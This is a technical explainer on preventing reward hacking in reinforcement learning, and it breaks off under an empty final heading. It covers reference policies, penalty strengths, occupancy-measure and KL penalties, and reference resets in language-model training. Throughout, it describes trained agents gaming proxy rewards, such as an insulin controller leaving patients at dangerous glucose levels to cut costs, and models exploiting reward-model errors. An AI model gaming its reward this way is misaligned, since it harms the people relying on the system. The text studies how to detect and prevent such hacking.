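# Choosing the reference policy and the penalty strength when the true reward cannot be measured

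## The two choices and why ordinary validation fails

An insulin controller is a program that reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose every few minutes and decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. Engineers can write one by hand or train one by reinforcement learning. In training, the program tries out doses on a simulated patient, a reward function turns each result into a number, and the program is adjusted towards choices that earn higher numbers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, trained a controller on a reward that tracked the monetary cost of treatment, although they wanted a healthy patient. The controller saved money by leaving glucose at unsafe levels. On a standard measure of health risk, where closer to zero is better, it scored −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the unremarkable controller that training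 started from.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual defence is to pick a policy that people already trust and to subtract a penalty from the reward when the program in training departs from it. Somebody then has to choose the trusted policy and the size of the penalty. Engineers normally settle such choices by trying several options and keeping whichever does best on the thing they care about, and here that is exactly what they cannot measure. (Laidlaw and colleagues could compute the health score because their patient was a simulation. They used it to find their best penalties, and they concede that a real designer could not.)

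### The terms, on one patient

The simulated patient comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Its learned controllers cut median health risk from 8.34 to 4.24 compared with older control algorithms, so reinforcement learning can control blood glucose well in simulation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) then used the simulator to test the effects of faulty rewards.

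In their version, the controller acts every five minutes and receives the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses. Those 48 readings and 48 doses are the *state*, and the next dose is the *action*. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in every state. For example, after a run of readings near 180 milligrams per decilitre, a policy might assign probability 0.8 to a dose of 0.1 units of insulin and 0.2 to no insulin.

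Each step earns a reward. The *return* of a policy π under a reward R is its long-run score, in which later steps count for less:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. At γ = 0.99, the value in the glucose experiments, a reward 100 decisions ahead (a little over eight hours) counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ keeps the return on the scale of a single reward, so a policy that earns −3 at every step has a return of −3.

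The *true reward* is the measure of what the designers want, which they cannot obtain, or cannot afford to evaluate, during training. For blood glucose one candidate is the negative of the Magni risk function. With the constants in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), it runs

risk(g) = 10 · (3.5506 · ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

where g is glucose in milligrams per decilitre. The risk is almost zero at 139, about 25 at 70 and about 30 at 300. (For comparison, the simulator in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the patient as dead below 70 or above 200.)

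The *proxy reward* is the hand-written or learned reward on which the agent trains. Pan and colleagues assume that insulin costs 32 cents per unit, so a proxy that counts only insulin cost gives a two-unit dose a reward of −0.64, whatever happens to the patient.

The "true" reward is simply what the designers want. Pan and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles swapped. Health risk was their proxy, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not afford the best treatment. Their larger models lowered the health risk but raised the cost.

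The last term to define is the *occupancy measure*, the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. The return is the average reward under this measure, so anyone who knows a policy's occupancy measure can score the policy under any reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds its method on this identity. Here are two policies with invented figures and only three glucose levels, to keep the arithmetic simple.

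| | Trusted policy | Cost-saving policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 139 (risk 0) | 90% | 30% |
| Time at 300 (risk 30) | 8% | 70% |
| Time at 70 (risk 25) | 2% | 0% |
| Insulin per day | 40 units, $12.80 | 10 units, $3.20 |
| True return (minus the average risk) | −2.9 | −21 |

The cost-saving policy wins on the proxy by $9.60 a day and loses badly on health.

The trusted policy in the table is the *reference policy*, also called the base or safe policy. The penalty measures how far the policy being optimised departs from it. In the insulin experiment, the reference policy was a neural network that imitated a hand-written controller. A reference policy need not be very good, but the proxy should make sense for the way it behaves. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes it as the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the proxy, or the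 behaviour that supplied the data for a learned proxy.

*Reward hacking* then means optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below what the reference policy achieves. Losing only part of an improvement doesn't count. A controller that climbs from the reference policy's −72,600 to −48,000 and then slides back to −60,000 has not hacked, because it still does better than the reference policy.

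### What the penalty does

The general objective is

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ · D(π, π_ref)

where R̃ is the proxy reward, D is some distance from the reference policy π_ref, and λ is the penalty strength (β in much of the language-model literature).

At λ = 0 the second term vanishes and the agent is free to hack the proxy reward, as the insulin controller did. At a very large λ, no gain in proxy reward can offset the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. This is safe but useless, because the designers already had that policy. A useful λ lies in between. The best penalised insulin controller that Laidlaw and colleagues found scored −47,500, against −43,400 for one trained directly on the health measure. It achieved about 86% of the available improvement, but they chose λ using the true reward.

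Actual training runs do not fully match this account of large λ, and raising the penalty as a precaution is not reliably safe. At the largest strengths in the same experiments, two kinds of penalised controller ended at −113,300 and −118,500, well below the reference policy they started from. A plausible explanation is that the agent must estimate the distance from samples, and a large λ multiplies the estimation error until it outweighs the reward.

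Sometimes no good λ exists. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, point out that keeping an agent near a safe reference involves a tradeoff between suppressing hacking and allowing real improvements. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy return of 0, a truly better policy has 5 at a distance of 4, and a hacking policy has 20 at a distance of 10. The better policy beats the reference only if λ is below 1.25 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 2.5, so no λ lets it beat both. A different distance measure or reference policy might.

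### Distance between actions, or between places visited

Most language-model training measures the distance between two policies by comparing the probabilities they give to each action, averaged over the states the agent visits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing occupancy measures instead, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. In their example, the reference policy drives a car slowly along a coastal road and stays on the tarmac. A slightly higher chance of a sharp right turn barely changes the action probabilities, but it puts the car over the cliff, where the reference policy never goes.

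The same can happen to a patient. Suppose, as a simplification, that glucose starts in range and that one skipped dose makes it permanently high. At each decision, the reference policy skips the dose with probability 0.1% and the trained policy with probability 3%. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy spends 9% of its discounted time in the high state and the trained policy spends 75%. Yet the average KL divergence between their actions (explained under the next heading) is only 0.018, because the two policies nearly agree while glucose is in range and agree completely once it is high. The KL divergence between their state occupancies is 1.26, nearly seventy times as large.

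An action penalty strong enough to stop the skipping would also penalize harmless changes. For example, splitting a dose into two halves five minutes apart is a large change when measured action by action, but it leaves glucose about the same.

For any reward between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies differ by at most the summed absolute difference between their occupancy measures. The corresponding bound for action distributions has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for each distance in a broad family of action distances and every increasing function used to scale it, there is some environment in which the penalised objective goes up while the true reward drops below that of the reference policy.

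The experiments matter more than the worst cases, which are built to be bad. When λ was chosen for each penalty using the true reward, the best insulin controller under an action penalty scored −73,400, no better than the reference policy. The best under an occupancy penalty of the same KL type scored −48,900. This advantage nearly vanished in a traffic simulator, where the action penalty scored −1,330, the occupancy penalty −1,250, and the reference policy −2,280. How much the choice of penalty matters evidently depends on the environment.

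In single-response language-model training, the choice between action distance and occupancy distance does not matter. A prompt arrives, the model writes one response, a reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The model does not influence which prompts arrive, so two policies can differ only in their responses, and the two distances are equal. For KL divergence, they remain equal even if each token (a word or fragment of one) counts as a separate action, because the state is then the text so far and exactly one sequence of tokens leads to it.

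Few other environments are like that. A coding agent can produce the same set of files through many different sequences of actions, and its tools may return different results on different days. So the choice arises again for agents that work over many turns.

### KL or χ²

Whichever things the designer compares, there remains the question of how to turn the comparison into a number. Both common answers start from the ratio μ_π / μ_ref, the share of time that the trained policy spends somewhere divided by the reference policy's share. Both average over the places that the trained policy visits:

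KL = average of ln(μ_π / μ_ref)

χ² = average of (μ_π / μ_ref − 1)

If the trained policy visits a place ten times as often as the reference policy does, that place adds 2.3 to the first average and 9 to the second, before weighting by time. If it visits the place a thousand times as often, the place adds 6.9 to the first and 999 to the second.

Suppose the trained policy spends 10% of its time in a state that the reference policy visits 0.1% of the time, and that the two otherwise behave alike. KL is then 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the state is ten times rarer under the reference policy, KL rises only to 0.60, while χ² rises to 99.8. (The main penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use is λ times the square root of χ², and that root still more than triples, from 3.1 to 10.) An exploit is usually in a state that the reference policy almost never visits. The KL penalty for visiting such a state grows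 so slowly with the state's rarity that a large enough proxy gain can outweigh it.

The severity of χ² makes it harder to estimate. The agent has to estimate these ratios, and Laidlaw and colleagues do it with a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' visited states apart. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio. KL uses that output directly, but χ² exponentiates it, which magnifies small errors. They had to clip the penalty and trim outliers from their estimate of χ², and training crashed without clipping.

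On the insulin task, the choice between χ² and KL made little difference, with best scores of −47,500 for χ² and −48,900 for KL. It mattered more in language models, where the choice between actions and occupancy no longer arises. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a small model five times with each penalty, at the strength that had done best, and had another model compare its answers with those of the reference policy. The χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs had a similar median, but one of the five hacked the reward and won only 12%. Five runs are a small sample, but someone who can deploy only one run should care about the worst of them as well as the median.

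### Validating on the proxy

The normal way to set a number like λ is to train one policy for each candidate value, score them all on validation data and keep the best. If the proxy is the only score available, we can predict the result without running the experiment. The weakest penalty will win, because it restricts optimization of the proxy the least.

Take two strengths, λ₁ < λ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies that maximise the penalised objective at each. Write J₁ and J₂ for their proxy returns and D₁ and D₂ for their distances from the reference policy. Each policy is the best one at its own strength, so

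J₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁D₂

J₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so the policy with the weaker penalty is at least as far from the reference policy, D₁ ≥ D₂. Substituting this into the first line gives J₁ ≥ J₂. Weakening the penalty therefore never lowers the proxy score, and a designer who chooses λ by that score alone ends up at λ = 0, the setting that led to reward hacking.

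Real training runs optimise imperfectly, so a plot of proxy score against λ may fluctuate, but a dip caused by one unlucky run is not evidence about anyone's health.

Testing on held-out patients does not help either, because it only checks whether the controller also saves money on new patients, and presumably it does. Scoring each run by its own penalised objective also favours the weakest penalty, since subtracting a smaller multiple of the distance from the reference policy can only raise the maximum. Scoring by distance alone picks the strongest penalty available.

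Language-model researchers face the same problem, but they often fix a budget K for the KL distance and maximise the proxy within it. A larger budget corresponds to a weaker penalty. In the setting of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), nobody observes the true reward, which eventually falls as the proxy is pushed up. The proxy curve has no kink where the true reward starts to fall. Experimenters can see this turning point only because they use a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgement and plot its scores alongside the proxy's.

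In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested several penalty strengths. The gold score, which stood in for the true reward, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds, choosing the penalty strength β amounts to choosing when to stop training, and the proxy score does not indicate when to stop.

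Before optimising a proxy, experts can score some of the reference policy's behaviour to check whether the proxy agrees with them. Agreement is useful, and a formula converts it into a value of λ, but it is very weak evidence that the proxy can be optimised freely. Pan and colleagues found hacking in several environments where the proxy and the true reward had a clearly positive correlation. Liu and colleagues explain that this correlation does not constrain the true reward at all on states and actions that the reference policy never visits, so the true reward can be arbitrarily bad there.

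### What is left to measure

Somebody building an insulin controller without access to the health score would still have some evidence to work with:

- Proxy scores, in any quantity and almost for free. On their own they favour the weakest penalty, but they do show how large the apparent gain is.
- Rollouts, meaning recorded runs of the reference policy and of each trained policy. These allow an estimate of the distance between the two. They also let a person look at what the new controller does that the old one never did, such as holding a patient at 300 overnight.
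- A few expert labels. A specialist can read fifty glucose traces and mark the alarming ones. Nobody can do that throughout training, since one run in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues took 50 million decisions, or about 475 years of patient time.
- Partial evaluations of the true reward itself, which may arrive late or cover only some patients. Pan and colleagues expect as much in traffic control and epidemic response, where designers may observe the true reward only sporadically or never. For insulin it might be a laboratory test every three months.

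## Building a reference policy from human data or a hand-written controller

A reference policy is usually built from records of people doing the task or from a hand-written controller. Either way, the designer has to turn the records or code into a policy that a training algorithm can measure distance from.

### Four simulators and their references

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties on four simulated control tasks, including insulin dosing, and had to build a reference policy for each.

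In the traffic simulator, cars join a busy highway from an on-ramp. Reinforcement learning controls some of the cars and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. With no penalty, the trained car on the ramp stops and never moves again. The average speed rises because highway traffic no longer has to make room for merging cars, but the drivers behind the stopped car wait forever. The researchers built the reference policy from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. Because designers often have only recordings to learn from, the researchers recorded the formula's driving and trained a neural network to imitate it, instead of using the formula directly.

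They did the same for insulin, where the original was a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, that the simulator's designers had already tuned. The controller sets the dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the sum of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing.

The pandemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 through a population. The agent sees test results and sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. The reference is a network that imitates a mixture of strategies, some written by researchers and some used by real governments. Imitating a mixture can produce behavior that none of the original strategies would. If one government locks down early and another late, a network that sees only today's test results may switch between the two strategies from one decision to the next.

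The last task is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. One square contains a sprinkler, and a robot standing there perceives every tomato as watered, so it collects a high proxy reward and no true reward. To build the reference policy, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement. Practitioners could not build a reference this way, because they would not need a proxy if they could train on the true reward.

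| True score (higher is better) | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy, no penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Insulin | −72,640 | −599,020 | −43,410 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Each reference beats the policy that hacked the proxy and leaves room for improvement, so these are fair tests of a penalty. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to build a reference, because the traffic and insulin networks imitate programs that can produce unlimited clean data, and none of the four references learned from the logs of an actual nurse or driver.

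### Cloning a demonstrator

The imitation method in the first three tasks was behaviour cloning, which turns recorded behaviour into a policy by supervised learning. It needs no reward function, which suits a designer who distrusts the only one available. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record what the demonstrator did, as pairs of state and action. The state should contain only what the clone will be able to observe later.
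2. Fit a policy π_ψ, usually a neural network with weights ψ, by minimising this loss over the N recorded pairs:

   L(ψ) = −(1/N) · Σ ln π_ψ(aₙ | sₙ)

3. Run the clone in the simulator from ordinary starting points, for as long as a training episode lasts.
4. Compare these rollouts with the recordings.

The loss is small when the clone assigns a high probability to what the demonstrator did. If a specialist gave 0.1 units of insulin and the clone assigns that dose a probability of 0.8, the pair adds 0.22 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. When actions are continuous, the network usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve, and each pair adds (a − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ, plus a constant.

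The third step is still needed when the clone has a low loss on held-out recordings, because the recordings contain only states that the demonstrator reached. The clone's small mistakes lead it to states that no recording contains, where its next action is little better than a guess and may take it even further from the recorded states.

Suppose the clone makes a serious mistake on one decision in a thousand and, in the worst case, never returns to the recorded states. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day. Over one day, the clone makes an average of 38 of them, or 13%, outside the recorded states. Over a week, the share rises to 57%. While mistakes are rare, the expected number of such decisions is about εH²/2, where ε is the error rate and H is the number of decisions. It grows with the square of H because a longer run has more chances for a mistake and more decisions that can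 follow one.

A reference policy built from human data can probably recover from mistakes more easily in glucose control than in driving. A missed dose usually leads to a high reading, and the recordings should contain plenty of high readings together with the right response to them. Driving recordings don't show what to do once the car has left the road.

For the fourth step, a designer can train a discriminator, without using any reward, to tell the recordings from the clone's rollouts. If the discriminator succeeds on runs it did not train on, the clone has drifted, and the states with the most extreme scores show where.

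When the demonstrator is a program, the clone is easy to correct. The designer runs the clone, feeds every state it reached to the original program, adds the program's outputs to the data and fits the clone again. This is the idea behind the DAgger algorithm. It requires a demonstrator that can say what to do in new states, and a clone that can recover from its mistakes. With human demonstrators the process is laborious, because somebody has to say what they would have done in thousands of odd situations.

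### When the clone cannot copy the demonstrator

More data does not always close the gap. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors caused by poor optimisation or too few demonstrations from errors that remain however much data there is, because the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does. For example, a human driver can read a hand gesture at an intersection that the car's sensors miss, and a humanoid robot has different limbs from the person it copies. Even two robots of the same make differ through wear. The cloned insulin controller could have a mild form of this problem, since a PID controller keeps a running total of past errors and a clone that sees four hours of readings may be unable to reconstruct that total.

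If the learner must make some mistakes, it has to find out which ones are expensive, and for that it needs to act in the environment. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues have the learner practise in simulation, with a reward from a classifier that separates its behaviour from the demonstrator's. To save time, they start each practice run from a state in the demonstrations. They prove that the damage from being unable to copy the demonstrator then grows in proportion to H, whereas for behaviour cloning it can grow with H². The bound is

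(expert's return) − (learner's return) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R| / n)

Here ε_Π is the worst-case gap, averaged over the demonstrated states, between the best improvement any action could bring and the best improvement available to the learner. More training cannot reduce it. The other two terms can shrink. In them, ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, n is the number of rounds of training against the classifier, and |R| is the number of possible rewards the classifier chooses among.

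The guarantee is useful only if ε_Π is small. Without such an assumption, there are problems on which every efficient imitator fails, even one that can query the expert.

Starting from the demonstrator's states also wastes effort if the learner can't reach them. A robot that can complete the second half of a backflip may still be unable to jump high enough for the first half. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from data produced by a less skilled policy that the learner can imitate. They report that this helped when the data covered what the learner's best achievable policy would do.

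A reference policy has to be trustworthy, but it does not have to be excellent. A mediocre demonstrator with the same sensors and body as the clone may therefore be a better choice than an expert whom the clone can only partly copy.

### Running a controller directly

With a hand-written controller, the designer can skip the cloning. Whether that works depends on the penalty.

A penalty on actions needs the probability that the reference policy gives to each action. A deterministic controller gives probability 1 to one action and 0 to all the others. The KL divergence averages ln(π/π_ref), so as soon as the trained policy gives any probability to a different dose, it divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. All departures from the controller then look equally bad, including a difference of a thousandth of a unit. Cloning the controller fixes this by giving every dose some probability.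 (In language models the question doesn't come up, because the usual reference is an earlier version of the model, which outputs probabilities anyway.)

An occupancy penalty needs only examples of where the reference policy goes. In ORPO, the training algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, each round runs as follows:

1. Collect a batch of trajectories from the policy in training and an equal batch from the reference policy.
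2. Train the discriminator to give high scores to the first batch and low scores to the second.
3. Lower each proxy reward according to the discriminator's score for that step. With a KL penalty, the new reward is R̃(s, a) − λ·d(s, a), where d is the score.
4. Update the policy on these adjusted rewards.

The reference policy is used only in the first step, to supply trajectories, so it can be a neural network or a hand-written controller. In principle it can also be a fixed log of human behaviour, although a discriminator could memorise a small log.

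If the discriminator sees both states and actions, a deterministic controller causes a problem. It takes only one action in each state, so the true ratio of occupancies is again infinite wherever the trained policy does something else. A real discriminator gives finite scores because it is a smooth function with limited training, but a designer should not rely on that. Showing the discriminator only the states avoids this particular problem. The trained policy may then give a different dose without penalty, as long as the patient ends up in states that also occur under the controller.

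The designer must also choose which parts of the state to include. Laidlaw and colleagues write that in the insulin task it helped to give the discriminator only the glucose readings, without the patient's history. But in the main results of their 2024 version, using states with actions scored higher than using states alone (−48,900 against −58,400), and they recommend trying both. That comparison relied on the true health score.

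A clone remains useful even with an occupancy penalty, because training can start from its network weights, which a hand-written controller doesn't have. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, the policy began as a copy of the reference network and improved from there.

### Clones that are too sure of themselves

An action penalty against a clone can be unreliable in states that no demonstrator visited, because the clone still outputs probabilities there, and they can be badly wrong.

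Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied clones that output a mean and a standard deviation. They found that the predicted variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, and kept falling as training went on. It should be large there, because the data hold no information about what the demonstrator would do. The cloning loss scores the network only on demonstrated states, so the network uses its capacity to fit those, and nothing in the loss keeps the variance sensible elsewhere.

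For two bell curves, the KL divergence from the clone is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / 2σ₀² − ½

where μ and σ belong to the policy in training and μ₀ and σ₀ to the clone. The part that depends on the difference between their average actions is (μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀². Take a trained policy that gives 0.1 units more insulin than the clone. If the clone's standard deviation is 0.02 units, this part comes to 12.5. If the standard deviation collapses to 0.002, it comes to 1,250. The force that pulls the policy back towards the clone grows a hundredfold as well, and it pulls towards a dose that the clone has more or less made up.

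To check that the small variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking robots, and changed only its variance, to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the training gradients exploded, and the returns fell or stopped improving. Even smaller values caused numerical overflow.

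Their remedy replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing a new state with all the stored demonstrations. Its variance in a state s is

k(s, s) − k(s, S) · k(S, S)⁻¹ · k(S, s)

where S is the set of demonstrated states and k measures the similarity of two states. Close to a demonstration, the second term cancels most of the first and the variance is small. Far from all of them, the similarities go to zero and the variance returns to its full value k(s, s). It therefore can't collapse in unfamiliar states.

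Rudner and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking robots, with 15 demonstrations per robot, and on a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen or open a door, with 25 demonstrations per task. The hand received a reward only for finishing the task. On the door, the new method reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps of interaction, and the previous best method needed four times as many.

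A second experiment on the door task is better evidence about the cause, because its reference policies differed only in their variance. They all had the same average actions, which by themselves opened the door about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, training reached nearly 100% success. With variances from neural networks, including the ensembles researchers often use to estimate uncertainty, success never rose above 20% and later fell. Those networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum does not solve the problem.

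The increase in training time was moderate. With 1,000 recorded steps from one of the walking robots, a round of training took 16 seconds, compared with 12 for a neural network. With all fifteen demonstrations, or 15,000 steps, it took 47 seconds, but a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well on that robot.

These experiments used the real reward, and the penalty served to make learning faster. The remedy is riskier when the reward is a faulty proxy. If the clone's standard deviation in an unfamiliar state rises to 0.2 units, the extra 0.1 units of insulin adds only 0.125 to the penalty. Rudner and colleagues count this as an advantage because it encourages exploration where there are no demonstrations. With a faulty proxy, however, those are also the states where an exploit is most likely. Widening the reference there keeps the agent from being forced to copy arbitrary actions,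 but it also lets the agent do nearly anything.

Later work on reward hacking has mostly avoided the choice. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a policy cloned from human data may act strangely in unfamiliar states, so a single unusual action can take the agent somewhere the reference is no longer a sensible guide. They give this as a reason to penalise occupancy rather than actions. An occupancy penalty discourages the agent from entering a state that the clone never reaches, regardless of what the clone would do there. A collapsed variance may have contributed to the poor results of action penalties on the insulin task, where the reference was also a clone, but that is a guess.

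### Sharing control with the controller

A hand-written controller can also be left running alongside the learned policy. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) combines the controller's action with the policy's at every step and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

They first turn a deterministic controller into a distribution. They add random noise to the state, about as large as the robot's sensor noise, run the controller on many noisy copies, and take the mean and variance of its outputs. If the outputs hardly vary, they substitute a minimum standard deviation. A designer could use the same method to get a finite KL penalty from a controller without cloning it.

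The uncertainty of the learned policy comes from training ten agents from different random starts. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the spread between their mean actions, so it is large where the ten disagree. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a new one with mean

μ = (μ_π σ_c² + μ_c σ_π²) / (σ_π² + σ_c²)

where π marks the learned policy and c the controller. Suppose that the controller outputs a speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learned policy a speed of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The robot's average speed is then 0.26, close to the controller's. Once the ten agents agree and their standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, it is 0.68.

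Rana and colleagues tried this on two tasks that each had a simple controller. In the first, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In the second, a robot arm had to reach a point while keeping its joints free to move in any direction. The policies learned with their method improved on the controllers by 116% on the first task and 282% on the second. A policy trained with a KL penalty towards the controller improved on it by 21% on the first task and learned nothing on the second. In a separate navigation test with a fixed start and goal, their method finished training without a collision, while the other methods that used the controller had several.

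The quality of the controller mattered. A controller that only steered towards the goal, without avoiding obstacles, still helped the robot learn but ran into things, while a random controller didn't help.

The controllers barely reacted to sensor noise, so the minimum standard deviation largely determined the spread of their action distributions. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, with actions scaled from −1 to 1. With much smaller values, the controller dominated and the policy failed to learn. With larger ones, the controller had too little influence to help. The minimum plays much the same role as the penalty strength λ, and Rana and colleagues could judge it by how well the robot did its real task.

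They did not test the method with a faulty reward, and there is good reason to doubt that it would prevent hacking. The ten agents disagree about unfamiliar states, but they share the same reward and stored experience. They would therefore agree about an exploit that all ten had practised, so the controller would lose its influence just where a designer wanted it.

### When there is no policy to trust

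Some tasks have no demonstrator and no controller. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way round this in the 2024 version of their paper. The designer first trains a policy on the proxy with no penalty, finds that it hacks, and keeps it. A second policy then trains on

maximise J(π, R̃) + λ · KL(μ_π ‖ μ_hack)

where μ_π and μ_hack are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the hacking one. The plus sign rewards the new policy for going where the hacking policy does not. In ORPO this takes one change of sign in front of the discriminator's score.

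They ran it on the same four tasks with a range of values for λ. The table gives the true scores and includes the reference policy only for comparison.

| | Reference policy | Hacking policy | Away from its actions | Away from its states | Away from its states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −58,230 | −1,100 | −1,070 |
| Insulin | −72,640 | −599,020 | −10,370 | −186,140 | −93,150 |
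| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −8.35 | −14.28 | −14.23 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 1.98 | 5.32 | 5.59 |

The occupancy versions improve on the hacking policy in every row, usually by a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that these versions consistently avoid reward hacking, but if hacking means ending up below the reference policy, only the traffic result avoids it and the other three do not. The traffic result is also better than the −1,250 that the best penalty towards the reference achieved in the same version of the paper.

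Moving away from the hacking policy's actions gave uneven results. In traffic it had no effect, perhaps because different pedal actions can still leave a car parked. On insulin it scored −10,370, about four times closer to zero than the controller trained directly on the health measure. Either that direct training stopped well short of the best controller or something is wrong with the figure, so the experiment needs to be repeated before the result can be relied on.

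A very large λ is also not a safe fallback with this method, because it pushes the agent as far as possible from one bad policy, in no particular direction. With a reference policy, it should in theory return the agent to trusted behaviour. An agent could find a second exploit in different states and collect both the proxy reward and the bonus for being different. The designer also has to recognise the first policy as a hack, which is easy for a car parked on a ramp and much harder for a treatment plan that goes wrong slowly.

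## Using an earlier checkpoint as the reference, and when to replace it

Language-model developers seldom have to build a reference policy, because ordinary training produces one. They first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then begin reinforcement learning. The usual reference is the supervised fine-tuned model, which is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before reinforcement learning.

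The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the main reasons for using the fine-tuned model as the reference. It is already fluent, follows instructions and produces the form of an answer reasonably well. Its probabilities are available for the KL penalty, and the reward model was often trained on its answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) follow the standard procedure in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and they train the reward model to predict the judge's choices. The training data for such a reward model contains plenty of text like the checkpoint's own and very little of anything else.

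### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt x and a response y, the policy that maximises the proxy reward r minus β times the KL divergence has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any policy π,

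E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

Suppose the reference model nearly always gives an ordinary answer with a proxy reward of 0, but once in a million times gives an answer that exploits an error in the reward model and scores 3. The best policy gives the exploit 2% of the time at β = 0.3, 77% at β = 0.2, and 99.8% at β = 0.15.

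Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the rewards are on the same scale.

### Moving the reference forward

Some developers replace the reference during training. After a few hundred steps they copy the current policy into the reference and carry on, which they call a reference reset. If π₀ is the original reference and every round of training reaches its ideal solution, the exponentials multiply:

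π_k ∝ π_{k−1} · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β)

Since k·r/β equals r/(β/k), k rounds at strength β have the same ideal solution as one round at strength β/k against the original reference. In the example above, one round at β = 0.3 leaves the exploit at 2%. A second round takes it to 99.8%, as a single round at β = 0.15 would.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on unusually long training runs at NVIDIA, explains that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy hardly changes. To keep training from stalling, the report's recipe resets the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy and restarts the optimiser.

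Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a fixed reference can stall training in another way. They measure the average number of responses one must sample to get one with the highest reward. In the problem they construct, this number is at most six for the starting model. Plain policy-gradient training then makes the best response exponentially rarer, even while the average reward rises, and takes exponentially long to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not help, because a strong penalty keeps the policy from reaching the maximum reward, and a weak one starts to pull the policy back only after the best response has become rare.

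With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. For a simplified class of models, Huang and colleagues prove that this method reaches nearly the highest possible reward with a reasonable number of samples and training steps. But their proofs are about the reward used in training, so if that reward is a faulty proxy and an exploit scores highest on it, the theorem guarantees that training will find the exploit.

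### The same proxy score with a better true score

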